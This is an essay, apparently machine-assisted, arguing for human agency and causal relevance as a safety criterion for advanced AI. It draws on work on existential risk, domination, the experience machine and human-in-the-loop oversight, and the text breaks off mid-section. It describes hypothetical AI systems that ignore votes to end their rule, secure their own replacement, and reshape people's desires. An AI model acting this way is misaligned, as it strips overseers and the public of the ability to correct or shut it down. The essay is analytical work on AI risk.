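# Preserving human agency and causal relevance as a safety criterion for advanced AI

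## What does the criterion ask for beyond human survival?

A safety criterion for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a test that a system, or an arrangement for using it, must pass to count as safe. One proposed criterion, preserving human agency, requires that people survive very capable AI and also keep the ability to form aims, change them, and act on them with effect. Some writers on AI risk favor it because they consider the simplest test, survival alone, too weak.

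The criterion has three parts. People should be able to originate new futures, which means adding aims and possibilities to those already available. They should be able to revise their purposes for reasons they can examine, without the change being the result of someone else's pressure or design. And they should have causal relevance, meaning that outcomes would differ if people chose differently.

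A population can easily pass the survival test and still fail all three parts of the agency criterion. One example is a hypothetical country where an AI system settles every important matter, including food production, hospitals, the budget, the laws, the school curriculum and the direction of research. Residents live past ninety, have friends and long holidays, and nobody threatens them. They can complain about a law and the system will reply politely, but their complaints have no effect on the law. The schools raise children to want roughly what is convenient for the system to provide, and residents choose their hobbies and careers from a list that the system wrote.

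Small changes to the country show that the parts of the criterion can fail separately. In the first version, schools teach children to debate which goals are worth pursuing, and adults change their minds about religion or family life when they hear a good argument. One group designs a city on the sea floor, and another proposes that the whole country live without machines one year in seven. The system records these proposals but follows its own plan. People in this version revise their purposes and imagine futures nobody had offered them, but they have no causal relevance for anything larger than a household.

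Now suppose that every five years the system publishes twelve plans for the country and carries out whichever one wins a referendum. Residents debate the plans seriously, and some have changed their preferences since the last vote because an opponent persuaded them. Their votes affect what happens to the country, but they cannot add a plan to the ballot, so they cannot originate anything. This resembles ordinary democracy, where most citizens also choose among options that other people drafted, except that a dissatisfied citizen in a democracy can found a party.

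In a last version, the system builds whatever residents ask for, including things it would never have thought of. It also uses schooling and daily stories, tuned to each person, to make everyone love gardens above all else, and it strengthens that love whenever it starts to fade. Residents invent many astonishing gardens and the system builds them, so their choices make a difference. But they cannot revise the purpose those choices serve. A resident who asks herself why gardens matter more than music will find a reason, but she cannot discover that the system put it there.

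### Agents, alignment and levels of agency

The system in this country is an AI agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contrasts such an agent with a simpler system that answers a question and stops. The agent is more autonomous: it chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and continues without asking for approval at each stage. This description does not require the agent to be conscious.

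Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue aims that people would endorse. Intent alignment is a narrower target that requires only that a system try to do what its users or operators want. It does not rule out the well-kept country, because the residents' grandparents may have explicitly asked for it, and the system may have tried its best to do what they wanted ever since.

Agency can belong to a person, a group, or humanity as a whole. A resident who chooses her own work and friends has some personal agency. A town has group agency if its people can agree to close a road and then close it. Humanity has agency to the extent that human choices shape where civilisation goes. Agency can be lost at one level and kept at another. People may run their private lives as they please in a world where no town, parliament or treaty can change anything. Conversely, if one dictator commanded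 an army of obedient machines, nearly everyone would lose influence, but a human would still decide where civilisation goes. A claim that AI "preserves human agency" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the level and, at the level of humanity, whose agency it is.

### Existential catastrophes that people survive

The idea that survival might not be enough predates current AI. It was part of the first systematic account of existential risk, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how widely they reach (one person, a locality, the globe) and by whether the outcome is endurable or terminal. Terminal outcomes for a single person include death, but also permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, even though a prisoner serving life may be well fed and healthy. Examples at the local level include permanent enslavement. Existential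 risks are those that are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defines them as risks that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher, gave the definition that most later writers use. In the introduction to *The Precipice* (2020), he describes existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He then divides the catastrophes by the state of society that gets locked in, meaning that people can no longer realistically change it. The state could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation stands but in a terrible form. People are alive in the last two. The *Existential catastrophe* topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site where much of this debate takes place,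 likewise concludes that humanity's potential can go unrealised even if the species survives indefinitely.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined simply as extinction. Humanity will inevitably die out, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the definition would need to say "premature" extinction. It would also leave out cases that analysts of existential risk find just as worrying, such as a nuclear war after which the survivors never get beyond subsistence, or an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

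Greaves's own preferred approach compares an event with extinction as a benchmark. Write E(now) for the expected value of the future as things stand, meaning its value averaged over the possibilities according to their probability. Write E(C) for the expected value if event C were to happen, and E(X) for the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

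E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves thinks 90% a natural choice and 50% a reasonable one.

The definition leaves a lot open when applied to the well-kept population. Set the expected value of the future at 100 and the value after extinction at 0, and suppose the whole world comes to live like that country, permanently. Someone who thinks most of the value of a human future comes from self-direction might put that world at 40. The loss would be 60, which is an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at 90%. Someone who thinks contentment is nearly all that matters might put it at 90, a loss of only 10, which is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Ord's category of dystopia is no easier to apply, since he describes a locked-in world with little or no value, and ten million comfortable people do not obviously fit that description.

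The standard definitions of existential catastrophe cover some futures in which people survive, but not necessarily every future in which people lose their agency. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) uses a separate premise to claim that permanently disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and he grants that a reader could question it. Ord also intends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, and Greaves allows that another intelligent and sentient species could replace humans without catastrophe. On either account, a flourishing civilisation of machines might fulfil "humanity's potential" while human beings had no influence on it. The agency criterion is stricter on this point because it requires that human beings make a difference.

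### Three ways to lose power

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Bales distinguishes three forms of it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, based on different senses of "power".

One party has power over another when it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. This can be harmless, as in an example Bales borrows of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its good. Bales calls illegitimate power of this kind domination. An AI system would dominate people if it forced them to work for its own ends or repressed them so that nobody could switch it off. On a view Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, a system that could do these things would dominate people even if it never did them.

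Incapacitation is the loss of power to do things, in particular to build a flourishing life with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. An AI system that acquired resources without limit could cause this without giving anyone orders, by taking the land and energy that people depend on.

Disenfranchisement happens when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a thriving society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The people would live well but have a say in almost nothing that happened afterwards. Bales does not decide whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the choice of word depends partly on whether the situation is bad, a question he mostly sets aside.

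The well-kept country, extended to the whole world, is a clear case of disenfranchisement. It largely avoids incapacitation, unless one holds that nobody can construct a meaningful life from a catalogue. It is harder to say whether it involves domination. The system uses its power for the residents' benefit, as the coach does, and on one view that Bales discusses, this means it does not dominate them. But the residents never consented, and nothing makes the system answer to their interests if it stops caring about them. I expect most defenders of the agency criterion to give this lack of consent and accountability more weight than the benefit to residents.

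Bales defines disenfranchisement at the level of the species, so a single human dictator's whims would still count as human influence. AI systems that steered civilisation indirectly, by shaping people's beliefs and preferences, would not be disenfranchising anyone in his sense, though he thinks they raise similar issues. The country of gardeners is an example of this indirect steering. The demand that people be able to revise their purposes therefore covers a case that the three categories do not clearly cover.

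Bales also warns against inferring from an AI system's growing abilities that people are losing theirs. Domination always disempowers somebody, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on strong assumptions, above all that some AI systems will pursue very large-scale goals over long periods, and he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He is writing about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any seizure, rests on different assumptions.

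### When lost agency becomes existential

People often delegate decisions, usually harmlessly, so Sienicki and Sienicki set a threshold for when a loss of human influence is existential. The loss must be extensive enough to curtail humanity's future, and it must be permanent, with no realistic means of restoring that influence. They say explicitly that dependence, temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control does not meet this threshold. They define meaningful agency as the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This does not require people to supervise every action or understand every machine.

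Suppose a parliament hands control of the electricity grid, hospital budgets and tax rates to an AI system for ten years, under a law that lapses unless members renew it. Human engineers keep practising in the old control rooms, and a second supplier has a replacement system ready. For that decade people have little influence over matters that affect them every day, and they may come to regret it. But they can take the decisions back, so the loss does not meet the threshold.

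Suppose that a century later every country has done the same. The renewal laws still exist, but the last engineers retired long ago. The AI systems design and build every machine that could replace them, and they disregard votes to end the arrangement. Parliaments keep their formal authority but cannot exercise it. If humans can never realistically regain control, this loss is existential, even if everyone is healthy.

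Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish these situations. H runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q is the probability that people avoid permanent loss of agency, given a specified hazardous process. During the ten-year delegation, H is low for the matters delegated, but Q may be close to 1. The opposite combination is more worrying. People could still be running almost everything while dismantling, one by one, the means of taking decisions back, in which case H would be high while Q fell. Sienicki and Sienicki offer H as a rough guide, not a calibrated scale, and a low value of either quantity does not show that an irreversible loss has already happened.

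That last point is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe permanence directly. In Greaves's thought experiment "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance that they continue to reasonably hope will win. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Greaves suggests that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that discovering the lock-in later would only reveal it. A safety test that required proof of permanence would therefore come too late. In practice, people have to estimate beforehand how likely they are to remain able to change course.

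The threshold also does not settle the case in which the country of gardeners has a working off switch that any resident may press, but the system has shaped their wants so thoroughly that none of them will ever wish to. The physical means of restoration exist, but whether they are "realistic" depends on whether the residents' inability to want them counts as an obstacle.

### One advocate's version

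KunYuan, the founder of a small AI laboratory in Singapore called TRANTOR LABS, discusses something close to that case in a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an opening disclosure, KunYuan reports writing the essay in Chinese, then translating and refining it into English with substantial help from AI systems, and takes responsibility for its claims. The essay's central term is "subjecthood death", which means that people go on living and institutions go on running, but people no longer have what they need to judge, take responsibility and shape the future.

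KunYuan most fears a mechanism that leaves people in their roles but reduces their participation to a formality. For example, a judge receives a draft opinion for which an AI system has already matched the precedents and ranked the statutes. She revises the wording and signs it. The record shows a human judge, but she may never learn which precedents the system left out. KunYuan contrasts this formal participation with substantive participation, and distinguishes a final decision (choosing among options that someone else has prepared) from judgment (defining the problem and weighing the evidence). In this sense, the twelve-plan referendum involves many final decisions but very little judgment. KunYuan makes a similar point about off switches, arguing that a right of veto has little value for people who can no longer tell when to use it.

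KunYuan calls this damage existential only if it reaches basic capacities such as judgment and responsibility, spreads across many areas of society, is hard to reverse, and weakens those capacities across generations. "Hard to reverse" is a looser condition than the one Sienicki and Sienicki set. KunYuan claims only that society is moving toward these thresholds, and lists findings that would count against this diagnosis, such as evidence that children who grow up with AI still learn to ask questions and check evidence for themselves. The essay is best read as a statement of the position, because its scenes of a judge, a manager, a researcher and a student illustrate how people could lose their judgment but are not evidence of how often they do.

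### Does the wider use blur the term?

A sceptic may object that "existential risk" once meant something definite and terrible, and that the term becomes useless if it also covers comfortable people with too little influence. The objection has some force, because philosophers do extend the term in different ways. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh reports that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count serious threats to the autonomy of living people as existential, alongside full or partial extinction. She would add futures in which average wellbeing is so low that they are as bad as extinction. As she reports it, the autonomy clause does not require the threat to be permanent, so a brutal regime that fell after ten years might qualify.

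Requiring the loss to be permanent removes most of the criterion's vagueness. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a framework for classifying ways in which people could lose control of AI, makes the same distinction between "strict" loss of control, from which no later action could bring recovery, and "bounded" loss of control, which is reversible. Unemployment, fading skills and a bad decade of automated government do not violate the criterion unless someone can show why people could never recover from them.

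Reporting the outcomes separately also helps. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and insist that evidence for one is not evidence for another. They divide the total probability of an existential outcome into the part with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the part without one. The well-kept population belongs in the second part. An analyst who leaves it out assumes, without argument, that its probability is zero.

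Greaves has some sympathy with people who find the word "existential" odd for outcomes in which everyone goes on existing. She answers that this would be a reason to pick another word, and that the broader concept would still need a definition. The agency criterion does not depend on the word. A ten-year delegation that people can end is not an existential catastrophe, but if they cannot influence their hospitals or taxes in the meantime, they have already lost some of what the criterion requires an AI system to preserve.

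## Why would agency matter if people were safe and content?

The residents of the well-kept country are healthy, have friends and are rarely unhappy. Anyone who thinks they have still lost something important has to explain what it is. Some philosophers hold that agency is valuable in itself. Others object to the residents' dependence on the system, even if it treats them well. Even people who care only about well-being can make a practical argument for agency, which is that people need it to protect themselves and correct their mistakes.

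### The experience machine

The best-known argument that contentment is not enough is Nozick's (1974) thought experiment, *The Experience Machine*. Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, forgets that she is in the tank, and comes out briefly to pick the next two years. Nozick asks whether anyone should plug in for life.

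Nozick's thought experiment targets hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. If hedonism were true, a sufficiently pleasant life in the tank would be better for a person than an ordinary life outside it. Nozick expects people to refuse the tank anyway, and he infers that something besides experience matters to them. He suggests that people want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. He also suggests that they want to be a certain sort of person, such as brave or kind, which a body in a tank is not, and that they want contact with a reality nobody manufactured.

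Only the wish to do things bears directly on agency. Nozick isolates it better with a variant, the "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. A novelist who used it would find her book in the shops, with real readers, without having written it. Nozick is most disturbed that such machines live people's lives for them. In a 1989 version of the argument, he adds that people also want their free choices to be real.

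The well-kept country is more like the result machine than the experience machine, because its residents have real friends and real holidays. Someone could refuse the experience machine because it is an illusion and see nothing wrong with the country. So the experience machine supports the agency criterion only to the extent that people refuse it because they want to act for themselves.

### Surveys of the machine

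Philosophers long assumed that people would refuse to enter an experience machine, which simulates a pleasant life. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), de Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life. The share was 13% if they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% if they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have. But *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each version went to 24 students, so the 13% represents three people.

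Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. A small majority thought Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the machine life was far more pleasant, so respondents might have valued reality but valued the extra pleasure more. When he reran the survey with the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris.

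| Choice offered | Survey | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's original machine | Weijers, reported by Rowland | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an undescribed real life | de Brigard | 24 | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison | de Brigard | 24 | 13% |
| Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | de Brigard | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine life more pleasant | Weijers, reported by Rowland | 82 | about 45% |
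| Boris, with both lives equally happy | Rowland | 81 | 90% |
| Enter a machine alone | Weijers | 140 | 58% |
| Enter alone, after family and friends have entered their own | Weijers | 101 | 32% |

*The Experience Machine*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, criticises Rowland for not offering the option "the two lives are equally good", which is the hedonist's answer. However, Rowland did ask people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris lost nothing by living in reality in this version, so even someone almost certain of hedonism had a slight reason to choose reality, in case hedonism was wrong. The 90% result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it cannot show how much.

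The last two rows of the table suggest that much of people's apparent attachment to reality is attachment to particular people. None of the surveys isolates agency. In the stories Weijers and Rowland used, people in the machine feel that they are making their own decisions but do not really do anything, and they are also deceived and cut off from other people. A direct test would offer two real lives with the same friends and pleasures, but let the person's choices make a difference in only one.

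### Aims beyond one's own comfort

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, the economist Sen argues for looking at people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and holds that neither can be reduced to the other because people have aims besides their own good. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* explains that Sen combines this distinction with another, between achieving something and being free to achieve it. Together they give four things to consider about a person: her well-being, her freedom to attain well-being, her success in her wider aims, and her freedom to pursue those aims. The last is agency freedom, and attempts to measure agency have built on it.

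Suppose a resident of the well-kept country wants it to take in refugees, although she expects to live in a smaller house as a result. The system could make her more comfortable without letting her do anything about the refugees, and a report on her well-being would leave out what she cares about most.

One objection is that the system could adopt her aim and admit the refugees itself. She would then have success without freedom, so what would she still lack? A defender of Sen's distinction can answer that she got what she wanted only because the system's aim happened to match hers. If she later wants something the system would not choose, her wish will have no effect. This answer is convincing when the aim is hers to pursue, but weaker when it concerns other people, since wanting a particular outcome for refugees does not in itself give anyone a claim to get it. In public matters, agency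 freedom therefore amounts to a share in the decision.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends choosing one's own plan of life. He writes that someone who lets the world choose it for him needs only an ape's talent for imitation, whereas someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, judge and keep to his decision. These faculties grow only with use, and Mill considers having them part of what makes a human life go well. He admits that a person could be kept on a good path without using them, but asks what that person would be worth as a human being.

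A critic could object that people can exercise judgment in many other ways. Residents of the country play chess, bring up children and look after friends in trouble, all of which take skill and thought. Mill's defender can reply that chess trains people to pursue a goal fixed by the rules, while choosing a plan of life includes deciding which goals to have. The country of gardeners lacks that choice of goals. The reply gives weaker support for preserving humanity's collective influence, because a resident could reflect at length and choose her own plan of life even if the country's parliament had no power.

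### The kindly master

Another objection to the well-kept country concerns the relationship between the residents and the system, and it applies however well their lives go. Philip Pettit, whose view of domination Bales uses, illustrated it in an interview with the magazine Persuasion with the Roman example of a slave who has a kind and gentle master. On the Roman view, having a master at all makes the slave unfree.

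*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's definition of domination to AI. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. A state can have great power without dominating its citizens if they can effectively contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

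Sparrow reasons that a superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices whenever it liked and that they could not stop it. Even if the AI were friendly, people would live like the pets of a kind owner. Consulting them before acting would not be enough, because the AI could ignore their answer.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument would also count against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. Such a God would fail every test that Sparrow sets, since people could neither overrule nor remove him, yet many people who value freedom would be glad if he existed. Luck adds that parents have power that their children cannot control, and that removing it would deprive children of the care they need. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving a suitable agent able to interfere when that is right. In his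 example, a decadent humanity resolves to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it, and an AI that can act against human wishes prevents the war.

Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. If so, a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm of domination, and the disagreement is about how large the benefit must be. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and their parents' power over them ends. Luck does not claim that a friendly AI would be the right sort of agent to hold such power, and whether people should defer to one wiser than themselves is a separate question.

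### Power without a will

Pettit's theory is about masters, and it assumes that a master has a will. Luck quotes him as requiring an ability to interfere "intentionally". Pettit (2026) makes the same assumption in *Domination and Subordination*, a reply to a critic who prefers the ideal of non-subordination. He describes the freedom that goes with that ideal as avoiding "rule by a will other than one's own". It is unclear whether today's AI systems have a will in this sense or future ones would, so whether an AI dominates people depends on what kind of system it is and who controls it.

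If a company or a government controls the system, the people it affects are subject to the will of those in charge. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that existing algorithms give technology executives and foreign parties influence over elections, while the people affected have little power over the algorithms and states struggle to hold the companies accountable.

A system that nobody controls may still pursue aims and choose among plans. If it could cut off a town's electricity because it judged this best, and nobody could contest the judgment, the town would be in much the same position as the slave. Pettit's account can reasonably cover this case, although doing so stretches the meaning of "will".

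Sparrow distinguishes a system designed so that it could never want to act against human interests from one that merely never will want to. The second would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it changed its mind. He concedes that this distinction strains republican intuitions. He also doubts that anyone could build the first kind of system, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

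Finally, imagine a system that has no aims and no controller, only rules that it applies forever and that nobody can change. Calling it a master makes little more sense than calling a river one. It might even reduce domination, for example by replacing an official who has power over every applicant because he grants permits as he pleases. But the rules would still close off choices, and Pettit himself accepts that external hindrances can make a choice less free. Beaumont, in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, defends Mill's related view that coercion can compromise freedom of choice even when it is not domineering. The residents' complaint would be that they had lost options and influence. Non-domination does not explain why that loss matters, so here the agency criterion has to rely on the other arguments.

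### From moral agents to moral patients

A moral agent can act responsibly and answer for what she does. A moral patient is someone whom others can benefit or wrong. A baby, for example, is a patient but not yet an agent. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues that automation will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents, and so reduce them to patients. He considers this a threat to civilisation because that ability and willingness are central to the values of modern liberal democracies. His argument doesn't rely on far-fetched assumptions about how intelligent machines will become.

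In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies that Danaher has to support his assumptions that AI will be friendly enough not to destroy people and that people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much for motivation and decisions. These objections challenge Danaher's forecast but leave open whether the outcome would be bad. In the example of the well-kept country, the AI is friendly and people depend on it by stipulation.

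The obvious objection is that moral patients matter as much as moral agents do. Nobody thinks less of a baby because she cannot keep a promise. A supporter of Danaher can agree and still think that adults who lost all responsibility would have lost something, since being generous or making amends requires being able to do otherwise. The country's residents can do both at home. But they have become patients in matters such as how their country treats the poor and the wars it starts, because they cannot take responsibility for them.

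### Who is worse off?

Welfarists, who hold that only well-being matters morally, can object to all these arguments that no one is worse off if residents are healthy and happy and never miss their lost influence. Restoring their agency might bring back bad governments and preventable deaths. A parent whose child survived because the system ran the hospital well may reasonably wonder why she should regret having no say in how it was run. Philosophers may also overestimate how much other people want to make up their own minds, because they like doing so themselves.

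Hedonists can also explain why agency seems valuable in itself. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* defends hedonism against the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, it argues that pleasure determines how all our desires form, so even the desire to stay out of the machine comes from pleasure. Similarly, people who act for themselves usually get better results, so they could come to want control for its own sake even if pleasure were the only good. The encyclopedia objects that Silverstein's argument requires everyone's motives to aim at pleasure, perhaps unconsciously, but most people's refusal of the machine suggests that they don't.

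Other welfarists identify well-being with getting what one wants, so they can say that someone who wants to act for herself loses out in the tank. But people disagree about whether this reply protects the theory. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the conventional view that the machine is a problem only for hedonists. One reason to doubt the reply is that the system in the country of gardeners has given residents desires it can easily satisfy, so the simplest version of the theory implies that their lives are going superbly.

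A defender of agency can answer that safe and content people who lack agency are worse off, even though they don't feel it. Nozick describes a man who takes pride in his art and his family, unaware that the critics snicker behind his back and his children detest him. Few people would want such a life for their own child. If deception can make a person's life worse without their noticing, powerlessness might too.

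Even so, the welfarists have a strong fallback position. Rowland describes a view on which contact with reality is good for people but pleasure counts for more, and one can hold the same view about agency. On that view, residents would have lost something of real value but still be better off than most people alive today. The arguments that agency is valuable in itself cannot rule this out, because they do not establish how valuable it is.

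### Choice in a nursing home

Some reasons for protecting agency should also appeal to welfarists. For example, having choices may make people healthier and happier. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they selected two floors with similar residents in a Connecticut home and randomly assigned each floor a different treatment. On the fourth floor, the administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves, and the residents received some small choices and a plant to look after. On the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff watered the plants.

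The fourth-floor residents became more alert and active. The database lists 45 people in the study and a non-response rate of 51%. Langer and Rodin went back 18 months later and found that 7 of 47 people (15%) in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of 44 (30%) in the comparison group. That difference helped make the study famous, but the published test had overstated its statistical significance, and the journal printed a correction in 1978. A standard comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven even if the treatment had no effect.

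Even that figure is calculated as if the residents' outcomes were independent, although each treatment was given to only one floor. A good nurse on the fourth floor, or an outbreak of flu on the second, could have produced some of the difference. The study offers some evidence that personal agency matters, but it has little bearing on whether people need a say in how civilisation develops. It also cannot separate the effect of having control from the effect of feeling in control. If the feeling alone produces the benefit, a system could use plants and encouraging speeches to make people feel in control while making every important decision itself.

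### Keeping a choice open

Agency lets people protect themselves. If the system in the well-kept country makes a mistake about food, or stops looking after the residents, they will need some way to resist or replace it. People also need to be able to correct moral mistakes. In 1700, many respected people accepted slavery and thought women unfit to vote. A perfectly obedient machine that permanently enforced their values would have prevented later generations from correcting them.

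Preserving the ability to correct mistakes can be worthwhile even when it causes delay and disruption. Suppose a society must settle a difficult moral question, such as whether some new kind of digital mind may be owned. The right answer has a value of 100 and the wrong one 0, and people are 70% confident in their best guess. If they fix that guess permanently, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If they instead adopt a temporary rule and keep investigating, delay and disruption reduce the value by 10. Assuming they then have a 90% chance of choosing correctly, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80.

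In general, write p for the chance that today's guess is right, q for the chance of choosing correctly later, V for the value at stake and c for the cost of waiting. Keeping the choice open is better when

(q − p) × V > c.

This condition can fail in several ways. If people are already 95% confident, fixing the answer is worth 95, while even a perfect investigation would yield only 90 after subtracting the 10 lost by investigating. Waiting is also worse if the investigation is too weak to change anyone's mind. If it points to the right answer only 65% of the time, someone who started out 70% confident should keep her original view whatever the result, and the society loses 10 without gaining anything. Worse, q can be lower than p. People may become crueller or fall for propaganda, and if their chance of choosing correctly drops to 60%, the open choice is worth only 50. Luck's warlike future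 is an example of this.

The option value of being able to revise a decision is also the same whoever does the revising. An AI that kept learning and changed its policies accordingly could keep the choice open as well as a parliament could. The argument supports human agency only if people know things about their own interests that the AI would miss, or if an AI nobody could correct would be less likely to notice its mistakes. Sparrow's worry about a machine with a fixed idea of human interests supports such a premise, but option value alone gives someone who trusts the AI to keep learning no reason to leave the decision with people.

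## What makes people causally relevant to an outcome?

Arguments for leaving decisions with people assume that we can tell when people are still making them. This is difficult because a person can take part in a decision without affecting it. Causal relevance means making a difference, but saying that a person "matters" to a decision can mean that the process cannot finish without her, that her judgment changed the result, or that she could change the result if she saw a reason to.

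### The officer who signs everything

Suppose an AI system at a bank reads loan applications and recommends whether to grant them. A loan officer, Anna, must sign each decision before the bank sends it out. In one month the system makes 1,000 recommendations, and Anna signs them all without opening the files.

Anna was a necessary step in every decision. If she had stayed at home, no applicant would have heard from the bank. But her judgment made no difference to the results, because a machine that stamped every recommendation would have sent the same 1,000 letters to the same people.

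The outcome does depend on Anna's signature, since the applicant would not have got her loan if Anna had refused to sign application 412. But Anna's signature doesn't depend on her judgment. She doesn't read the files, so nothing about the applicant and nothing she believes about lending could have led her to refuse. If causal relevance is to be part of agency, it has to mean that outcomes depend on what people think and want.

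### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two arrangements by their causal structure. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but she can prevent, change or override them from outside. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

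A small design change can turn a person whose approval is required into one who can only veto. On an established scale of automation, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux point out that it changes the kind of role the human has. If she falls asleep, the computer carries out none of its suggestions at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

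Now add two more officers, Ben and Carla, at banks where each decision goes out after a day unless the officer stops it. Ben reads the files and stops 30 of 1,000 decisions. Carla reads just as carefully, but her bank's system has a good month and she finds nothing to stop. An auditor then slips 50 faulty recommendations into each officer's queue, with these invented results:

| Officer | Position | Decisions that needed the officer's approval | Decisions changed | Planted errors stopped |
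|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | In the loop | 1,000 | 0 | 0 of 50 |
| Ben | On the loop | 0 | 30 | 40 of 50 |
| Carla | On the loop | 0 | 0 | 45 of 50 |

Anna's and Carla's ordinary records both show that they changed nothing, and only the planted errors show that Carla could have changed an outcome. Baum and Laux discuss someone in Carla's position, who watches and deliberately does not intervene. They conclude that she makes no causal difference to the particular decision, although she would have stopped a defective one. Ben is necessary for the 30 outcomes he changed, but the process as a whole would have run without him.

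Being a necessary step is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has agency. Counting the decisions a person changes is better, but it would rank Carla and Anna equally and reward an officer who overruled good recommendations at random. The ability to intervene comes closest to what the criterion needs, provided the person would use it when she had reason to.

Baum and Laux stress that this ability requires information, capacity and authority as well as a button. In their example, a clinician loses her independence while overseeing a system that warns of danger to intensive care patients. After long use, her view of risk has come to match the system's. She can still override it, but she may no longer notice the cases it misses. A person also needs time to act. Nobody can correct a car's emergency braking while it happens, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.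 Baum and Laux call this anticipatory and count it as a form of being on the loop, as long as the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that resembles Anna's. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. The company's internal investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. However, staff reportedly added the slogan later and never sent it up for approval. The managers who signed without reading were like Anna, but the slogan could be published without their approval, so careful reading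 might not have prevented the scandal.

### Freedom, influence and adaptation

A theory of agents helps explain what Anna lacks. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues ask what bacteria, people, football teams and some software have in common. They use "agency" to mean goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in a particular direction.

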